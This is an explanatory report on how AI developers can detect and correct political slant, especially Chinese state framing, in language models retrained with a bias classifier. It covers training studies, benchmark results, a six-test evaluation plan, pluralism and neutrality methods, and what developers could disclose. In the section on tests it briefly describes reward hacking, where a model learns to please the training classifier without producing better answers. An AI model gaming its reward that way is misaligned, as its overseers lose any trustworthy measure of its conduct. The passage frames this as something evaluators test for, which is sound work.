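The experiment probably overstates what happens in ordinary training, because Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text and was given this material in one concentrated dose. But Waight and colleagues also found that 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in a widely used training collection share long passages with state-coordinated media. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share is between 3 and 24 percent. Both studies can be right, because a base model may have learned the state's way of describing the Communist Party without favoring China in an invented border dispute.

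Finding the responsible training step requires either controlled training or a model whose developer releases copies from each stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used such copies of OLMo, an open American model, to trace a preference for harmless options. In one version, the preference appeared abruptly at direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Another version went through the same sequence of stages but never acquired the preference. Its DPO pairs compared reasoning quality instead of an assistant's conduct, so the content of the pairs seems to have mattered more than the method.

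Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on survey questions that two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answer differently. They varied the share of examples with each group's answer from 0 to 100 percent. When the models answered without reasoning first, they exaggerated the imbalance. If 70 percent of the examples gave one group's answer, the model gave that answer more than 70 percent of the time. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning or a sequence ending in DPO exaggerated most, and those trained with a sequence ending in GRPO exaggerated least. Other models also picked up the preference when they learned from a trained model's outputs on tasks with no opinion questions. Nobody has repeated this with Chinese and Western framing, but the results suggest that ReAligned-Qwen3.5's example answers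 could have given it a slant before the classifier's reward had any effect.

### Results that do not fit one scale

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American language models two surveys of moral values and compared their answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. All 20 models answered more like the Americans. On questions about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified, the models' similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, on a scale from −1 to 1. This gap was only about 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models than for the American ones. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap only slightly.

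Much of the gap came from a few subjects. The models' answers, like the Americans', were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese participants' answers, and less accepting of corporal punishment. None of these subjects concerns the Chinese government. A model can repeat Beijing's account of Xinjiang and still give answers about family life that are more common among Americans than among Chinese people, so a tester who reports that a model is "China-biased" should specify the subject. The result also supports distinguishing the Chinese state's framing from what Chinese people think.

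Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, tested models' opinions about history. They gave each model a neutral description of an event and two statements, each written from one country's viewpoint, and asked which was correct. The model could also answer that both were correct or both were wrong. On events involving the United States and China, Qwen 2.5 chose the American view 31.0 percent of the time and the Chinese view 21.4 percent. The difference is only four answers out of 42, so it doesn't show that Qwen favours America. But a much smaller Qwen model of the same generation strongly favoured China in Bladon and Bent's test, which suggests that a large preference in one test may not appear in another.

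The researchers then named the country behind each statement, first correctly and then with the two names swapped. GPT-4o-mini's results changed sharply:

| Labels on the statements | Chose the US view | Chose the Chinese view | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 19.0% | 0% |
| Correct | 71.4% | 21.4% | 7.1% |
| Swapped | 26.2% | 31.0% | 42.9% |

Swapping the country names also makes the attributions false, so the results don't necessarily show that the model judges statements by the country attached to them. If a statement defending American sanctions is labeled "China", a careful reader might reject it as misleading. The large number of "both wrong" answers is consistent with that, and Salnikov and colleagues suggest confusion as a possible cause. Using an invented conflict avoids this problem because nobody has a real position on it.

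The third complication is that a model can become more forthcoming and more slanted at the same time. Yang and colleagues found this across four generations of Qwen. The typical answer also grew from 203 to 806 characters, and among the state-aligned answers, the share that openly endorsed the official position rose from 47 to 75 percent. A search for refusal phrases found 73 percent of the refusals but only 4.6 percent of the state-aligned answers, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that the newer models were more open.

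### Six tests for a retrained model

These results suggest six tests for a model trained with a bias classifier. The developer should run each test before and after that training, because a score for the finished model alone doesn't show what the training changed.

| Test | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|
| Swap the countries | The model judges the same act differently depending on who did it |
| Ask in several languages | The slant, or the repair, exists in only one language |
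| Hide the source from judges of different origin | A judge's prejudice passes for a slant in the model |
| Count refusals separately | The model stays silent, or has replaced silence with slanted answers |
| Check facts apart from wording | The model omits or invents facts in neutral prose, or wraps true facts in loaded phrases |
| Grade with more than the training classifier | The model has learned to please the classifier without giving better answers |

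The first test works best with invented events, with the countries listed in both orders and each country placed in both roles. Invented country names can still carry cues. Bladon and Bent made up eight countries, and Qwen favoured "Zhaodong" most and "Bretherland" least. For real subjects, the tester can apply Kelly's symmetry rule to matched cases, such as a Chinese loan and an American loan on similar terms. A model that condemned every lender equally would pass this test, so the check on facts is still needed.

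For the second test, native speakers should write or check the questions in each language. The set should include subjects unrelated to China, to measure any general difference in warmth between languages. It should also cover languages other than English and Chinese, because a model retrained on English prompts may still answer with its earlier framing when, for example, someone in Colombo asks about the Belt and Road in Sinhala.

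If users will have web search, the tester should also run the questions with search switched on, because retraining the model doesn't change what it finds online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that giving models such articles to consult widens the differences between their answers in different languages. The effect is especially strong for state media aimed at foreign audiences.

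Waight and colleagues translated both answers into the same language and showed them, unlabelled, to nine research assistants, to hide each answer's original language and source. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3 percent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time, so the translation itself had not made the Chinese answers seem more favourable.

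The choice of judge can change the size of a result even when the direction stays the same. When Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers for Yang and colleagues, Chinese models used state-aligned framing 3.2 times as often as the others. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the ratio was 1.6, and the majority of three human experts also gave 1.6 on a smaller sample. Both AI judges are American. A tester should add at least one Chinese model and one from a third country, and have people of different backgrounds label a sample. If the judges disagree, the tester should report the range instead of an average.

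The tester also has to decide whether to divide by all the questions or only by those the model answers. Suppose a model gets 100 questions. Before training, it refuses 60, gives state framing in 10 answers and answers the other 30 well. After training, it refuses 5, gives state framing in 40 answers and answers the other 55 well. The share of questions with bad results, meaning refusals or state framing, falls from 70 to 45 percent, but the share of answers with state framing rises from 25 percent (10 of 40) to 42 percent (40 of 95). Users would notice both changes, so the tester should publish all the counts.

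To check the facts in an answer, the tester needs a written list for each question, including facts that are awkward for each side. For a question about the Belt and Road, the list would include both the borrowers who struggled to repay and the research that disputes the debt-trap account of Hambantota. Failing an answer for missing any item on the list is too strict. Under such a rule, 84.7 percent of all answers failed in Yang and colleagues' experiment, and models made outside China failed slightly more often than Chinese ones.

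The kind of failure was more informative. Of the state-aligned answers that failed, 57.0 percent invented or relabelled facts, compared with 12.9 percent of the other failed answers, which mostly left facts out. The tester should therefore mark each fact as Nous Research does, separating missing facts from contradicted ones, and have someone else judge the wording.

The last test matters most for a model like ReAligned-Qwen3.5, whose published benchmark doesn't identify its grader. The training classifier's score is still worth keeping, because it is a sign of reward hacking if the score improves a lot but people reading the same answers don't see the improvement. Before using any grader, the tester can check it on the four invented answers about the Belt and Road. A grader that prefers C, which states the debt trap as fact, to B, which presents competing views, will hide the slant that this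 training might produce.

Small samples and chance can mislead here too. Salnikov and colleagues' 42 answers covered only 14 events, each asked about three times. Training results also vary by chance. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* compared ten small models that differed only in their random starting conditions. Their overall stereotype scores on one benchmark varied by about 4 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19. A developer who sees a change on one topic after a single training run should repeat the run, or at least test many more questions on that topic, before attributing the change to the reward.

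If the tests find a slant, more reward training may not remove it. Liu and colleagues further trained models with preferences of different strengths on new mixtures of opinions. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought every model back to the middle. DPO on a balanced mixture left them close to where they had started, and for some models no mixture worked when the sequence included GRPO. A likely reason is that a model with a very strong preference gives nearly the same answer every time, so GRPO has little to compare. A developer whose model has learned to write C should therefore first fine-tune it on new example answers like B, then adjust the reward.

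## Using more than one reference point

None of the six reference points has everyone's agreement, so a developer who retrains a model on answers like B still relies on a disputed standard. The developer can name one standard openly, keep the labellers' disagreement in the data, train the model to present several views, or accept approximate neutrality. These options can be combined, but each involves a further choice about values.

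### Declaring one standard

In *C-VARC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 257,609 short rules of conduct based on the core socialist values that Chinese regulations require AI services to uphold. Most of the rules came from Chinese sources, including the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the party newspaper People's Daily. The rest came from two English-language collections, after a Qwen model removed whatever did not fit the framework. Forty trained annotators reviewed 36,000 of the rules, with chance-corrected agreement above 0.85. But they were told to rewrite any rule that conflicted with the framework, so their agreement shows that they understood the official values, not that Chinese people share them. Wu and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they write that the collection is neither universal nor exhaustive and does not represent every individual preference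 in Chinese society.

They also tested on which themes the values are widely shared. Seven models and five Chinese annotators read 170 scenarios on six sensitive themes and chose among an action based on a C-VARC rule, one based on a contrasting rule from the English-language collections, and a distractor. On drugs, the models chose the C-VARC action 99.6 percent of the time and the annotators always did. The models chose it least often on politics, where they averaged 57 percent, with Qwen2.5 at 86 percent, GPT-4o at 47 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 25 percent. The annotators averaged 86 percent on politics, though one chose the C-VARC action only 68 percent of the time. Politics is the subject for which a developer would want a classifier of answers about China. The annotators' lowest average was 80 percent, on prejudice.

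By contrast, the *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026), from the Zurich research group EuroSafeAI, grades 17 models on human rights, support for democracy, historical accuracy and resistance to socially harmful requests. It cites the EU's AI Act and the European Court of Human Rights as its basis. Piedrahita (2026) describes one method from the research behind the democracy grades. The method combines a psychological scale of authoritarian attitudes with tests of which world leaders a model favours and whom it names as role models.

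*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in eight languages on 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones, and accepted more limits in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The first result shows that a single declaration can still leave room for dispute. The Chinese government has long put economic development first among human rights, while many Western critics concentrate on civil liberties, so a developer who uses the Declaration has to decide how much each article counts.

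A declared standard at least lets outsiders check how the developer applied it. EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* (2026) for DeepSeek V3.2 has no score for historical accuracy, so its total reads "NaN" ("not a number") and its grade is D. The main table gives the same model a B and 73 points, which matches the average of the other three scores. Historical accuracy, the criterion closest to an evidence standard, thus appears to have had no effect on the 73-point total, although EuroSafeAI's *Research Line* describes a dataset of 500 contested events from 45 countries for measuring it. EuroSafeAI labels the scores preliminary.

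The best argument for a universal standard is that it protects people from their own governments. If the local standard is whatever the state approves, a Uyghur student in Xinjiang will learn less from a model about the camps there than a student in Paris will. The Chinese diplomat Peng-chun Chang helped draft the Universal Declaration, so it is not simply a Western text. The argument for local standards is that people disagree about surrogacy, family duties or the limits of free speech without anyone being ignorant or oppressed, and a standard presented as universal may carry the assumptions of whoever wrote the test. Samway and colleagues accept that interpretations of rights vary between cultures and call for tests based on the African and Southeast Asian human rights charters.

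A local standard seems most defensible for judging conduct among people who share it, and is least defensible when the question is about the government that wrote it.

### Keeping the disagreement in the labels

A developer who does not want to choose one standard before collecting labels can postpone the choice. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, replace the usual majority vote with a jury that the developer specifies. The method has four steps:

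1. Keep every annotator's separate labels, along with characteristics such as gender, race and politics.
2. Train a model to predict how each annotator would label a new text, much as a film service predicts a viewer's rating.
3. Specify a jury, for example six men and six women with a certain mix of political views.
4. Draw 100 juries that fit the description, predict their votes and take the median result.

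The program can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision. But with majority voting, a change in the pool of annotators can reverse a label without anyone noticing.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The 16 juries they analysed were more diverse than the original annotators, who were 74 percent white. On average, the juries changed 13.6 percent of a standard classifier's decisions. Annotators disagreed more often about the comments whose label changed, with two annotators disagreeing 46.4 percent of the time, compared with 37.2 percent for the other comments.

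For answers about the Belt and Road, a developer could choose a jury of four Chinese people, four Americans and four people from borrowing countries. But the program can only imitate people who have already labelled texts. A collection with only one label per text offers no jurors to choose from, and the one behind Hartford's classifier appears to be of this kind. A developer can also choose jurors who will give the result it wants, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that racist jurors would produce a racist classifier.

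A simpler alternative is to predict one rating for each group. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) mentions a 2023 method by Fleisig and colleagues that predicts annotators' ratings for specific groups. Gordon and colleagues model individuals because a single rating for each group hides disagreement within the group. That disagreement matters a great deal for questions about China, since one "Chinese" rating would combine the views of a party official and a dissident.

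### Answers that contain more than one view

The language model itself can also be plural. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways:

- **Overton pluralism:** the answer covers every reasonable view. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable. Answer B, which sets out competing views of the Belt and Road, is a modest example.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model faithfully takes a given perspective on request, such as the Chinese government's case for the programme.
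- **Distributional pluralism:** over many answers, each view appears as often as it does in a chosen population. If 60 percent of Kenyans welcomed the loans, 60 percent of the answers would too.

In each case someone has to decide which views are reasonable, which perspectives the model may take, or which population it should match. Matching a population also suits a survey simulation better than a chatbot, because a user who asks once sees only one view.

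Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured the first kind with 1,208 Americans and 60 questions. Participants voted on one another's statements, and the researchers grouped people who voted alike into viewpoints. An answer covered a viewpoint if the people who held that viewpoint rated how well the answer represented them at 4 or more out of 5 on average. Eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 means that every viewpoint is covered. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the score to only 0.69.

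The score depends heavily on how much each viewpoint counts. The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered only two of them, the largest (held by 61 percent of participants) and one held by 5 percent, would score 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 if all viewpoints counted equally. It would score 0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66 if each counted in proportion to its supporters. Equal weighting protects small minorities, but it also lets a rare opinion count as much as a common one, which proportional weighting prevents.

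Covering more views is also different from seeming neutral. Among seven models from an earlier study of political slant, those with higher coverage tended to look more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish the pattern, but it is plausible because a vague centrist answer can avoid offending people while representing almost no one's views.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the target also depends on who proposed the viewpoints and who judged them defensible. It advises checking LLM judges against people, especially on views unfamiliar to the judge. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer views once the user reveals a belief during a conversation.

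Researchers disagree about whether post-training reduces diversity. Sorensen and colleagues found signs that it makes models match populations less closely, while *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes much of the apparent loss to longer answers that combine views the base model gave separately. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to combine views.

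A reward for one side works against all this. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, explain why with the standard formula for training that combines a reward with a penalty for leaving the base model. For two competing views, the best policy under that formula has

odds after training = odds before training × e^(β × difference in reward)

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose that the two views start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward. With β = 10, the odds become e^1, or 2.7 to 1. With β = 50 they become e^5, about 148 to 1, so a slight preference in the labels turns into near certainty.

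Dierking and colleagues then trained three models to favour one side of cultural questions, such as individualism versus collectivism. The models came to choose that side by default, as intended, but they also became worse at taking the other side when told to, including on topics left out of the training. Most failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer recognise which answer expressed the requested view. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged.

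The experiment did not involve framing about China. If the effect carries over to that subject, a model rewarded for Western framing might not give a diplomat an accurate account of Beijing's position, even when asked for one. A developer can check for this by asking the model for both governments' cases before and after training. Dierking and colleagues also propose setting a target mix of views and maximising the reward only while the model stays close to that mix, but the developer still has to choose the mix.

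### Approximating neutrality

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no model can be fully neutral. A moderate answer is also a political position, and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. The ideal of neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance. The people who choose the training data and rate the answers add their own biases. But Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to come closer to it.

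| Applies to | Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines | Withholds information, and is biased if only one side's questions meet it |
| One answer | Avoidance | The model gives a related fact instead | May frustrate the user or seem to endorse the fact |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Long answers, and disputes about "reasonable" |
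| One answer | Output transparency | A label tells the user that the answer is slanted | The slant remains |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | All users and similar topics get the same treatment | No room for personal needs |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's bias | Reinforces that bias |
| One system | System transparency | The developer publishes known biases | They may still sway users |
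| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different biases | Confusing, and works only if the biases are known |

Under reflective neutrality, a user who trusts Beijing would get A, the official account, and a user who distrusts it would get C, the debt-trap accusation. Both might be satisfied, but neither would learn what the other side knows. Reasonable pluralism and system transparency look more useful for questions about China because they give the reader something to check.

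*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a testable definition of a neutral answer as one that people on opposing sides approve of as much as possible and about equally. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated answers to questions on 20 disputed policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.60 from the more conservative side of each issue and 0.72 from the more liberal side. When it wrote one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs, the averages were 0.68 and 0.69.

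Many people will accept an answer that includes their opponents' views, but not on every subject. Answers that took only the participant's side scored about 0.75, and balanced answers scored less than 10 percent lower on average. On abortion, however, balanced answers scored 26 percent lower among conservatives.

The method does not require a single left–right scale, so researchers could in principle use it for Chinese lending, with Kenyans or Sri Lankans as the groups. It would work badly for the Tiananmen killings, because researchers cannot freely survey people in mainland China about them and censorship has shaped what many people there know.

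### Combining two classifiers

Suppose a developer builds one classifier on the average view in China and another on the average view in the United States. Both score answers to the question of whether Chinese lending has been good for Africa, and a higher score means a more acceptable answer. Answer 1 praises the loans and scores 0.95 on the Chinese classifier and 0.30 on the American one. Answer 2 weighs the benefits against the drawbacks and scores 0.60 on the Chinese classifier and 0.55 on the American one. These scores are invented.

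| Rule | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two scores | 0.625 | 0.575 | Answer 1 |
| Weighted mean, 40% first and 60% second | 0.56 | 0.57 | Answer 2 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.30 | 0.55 | Answer 2 |
| Both scores must reach 0.5 | Fails | Passes | Answer 2 |

Neither answer beats the other on both classifiers, so the scores alone don't determine which is better. Sorensen and colleagues call a rule that turns several objectives into one number a "commensurating function", and choosing one is a value judgment. With the mean, one group's enthusiasm can make up for another's objections, while using the minimum protects the less satisfied group but ignores everything above the lower score.

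The choice between the mean and the minimum matters even more under GRPO. In a group of only these two answers, the higher-scoring answer gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, so switching from the mean to the minimum reverses which answer training reinforces.

A rule based only on the difference between scores would rank a refusal that scored 0.10 on both classifiers above both answers, because its scores are equal. Stray and colleagues avoid this by first discarding any answer if another scores higher for one side and no lower for the other. Answer 2 scores higher than the refusal on both classifiers, so the refusal drops out, and answer 2 then wins because its scores are closer together.

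Taking the minimum also makes sense only if 0.55 means the same thing on both classifiers. Suppose half the texts in the first classifier's training data were acceptable. If only 20 percent had been, its odds would be a quarter as large, and its scores would fall from 0.95 to 0.83 for answer 1 and from 0.60 to 0.27 for answer 2. The lower score would then be 0.30 for answer 1 and 0.27 for answer 2, so answer 1 would win. A developer should put the classifiers on a common scale before combining them, for instance by checking both against answers that people from each country have rated.

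### When balance is false

Critics of plural standards usually object that they produce false balance by treating a weak claim as equal to a strong one. For example, an answer that accurately reports the 1989 killings in Beijing might score 0.98 on a classifier based on evidence and 0.02 on one based on the Chinese government's position, while an evasive answer scores 0.30 on both. If answers are ranked by their minimum score, the evasive answer ranks higher because the accurate one scores so low on the government-based classifier, regardless of its score on evidence.

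This is a good objection to balancing facts, but not to balancing values. Stray and colleagues limited their study to values, asking whether people favour a carbon tax, not whether the climate is changing. A developer can build the same limit into the reward by checking the facts first. An answer that denies a well-documented event would get no reward, and only answers that passed would go on to the classifiers that represent different values. The check would also need to cover omissions, or evasive answers would pass.

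The rule is hard to apply. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if it "can be conclusively verified" or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. They call it reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Taken literally, that last condition would let a state make the denial of an event count as reasonable by censoring the evidence until enough people believed the denial. Sorensen and colleagues allow further restrictions from above, and for events like Tiananmen a developer would need one that puts evidence ahead of popularity.

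People also complain of false balance when the dispute is about values. One participant in the study by Stray and colleagues rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin". Vouchers are a policy choice, and one side's preference does not become a fact because people feel strongly about it.

The opposite mistake occurs too. Fisher and colleagues asked models opinion questions based on the UN's declaration of rights and expected direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8 percent of the time. Calling this false balance assumes the rights are settled, which is a moral judgment, though one with wide formal support.

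Some claims fall between settled fact and value judgment. China's motive for lending, for example, is a factual matter, but the evidence is incomplete. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has or how certain it is, although they note that this is difficult for language models. In Answer B, this could mean adding that the research on the Hambantota lease counts against the debt-trap theory.

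### Who chooses, and what they should publish

*Whose Alignment?* (2026) describes the values that AI should follow as "plural and contested", citing the philosopher Iason Gabriel's 2020 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Gabriel argues that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines.

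This shifts part of the question from what the standard should be to how people choose it. Gordon and colleagues call their juries a form of procedural justice because the method aims for a proper process but does not guarantee a fair result. They want organisations to publish each jury's make-up so that the people affected can object to it, much as lawyers in American courts can challenge the improper removal of a juror.

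A fair procedure for a classifier about China would need to include people in China, people who have left it and people in the countries that borrow from it. It would also need to let them disagree with their governments safely, which a company working openly inside China probably cannot promise. Anonymous labelling and recruitment abroad would help, but people who have left a country may differ from those who stayed. A developer can still choose a standard, but should not present it as generally agreed.

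Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that lists a model's leanings and their likely sources, including the training data and the make-up of the teams that built and tested it, with separate labels for different countries and languages. They leave open who should decide what goes on it. Disclosure has limits, since they cite evidence that a biased model can sway people who know about the bias. It does let buyers, researchers and users find the decision they object to. For a model trained with a bias classifier, the developer should publish:

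- the reference point, the reasons for choosing it and who approved it
- the full written criteria, with examples that show how labellers treat refusals and quoted claims
- who or what labelled the texts, how the developer recruited them and how often they disagreed
- the number of training texts in each class and any weights
- the exact reward rule, including thresholds and the method for combining several scores
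- test results by language and by judge, with refusals and factual errors counted separately
- who paid for the work, and how an outsider can challenge a label

Hartford's model card covers some of this, but leaves out the labellers and the number of texts in each class.
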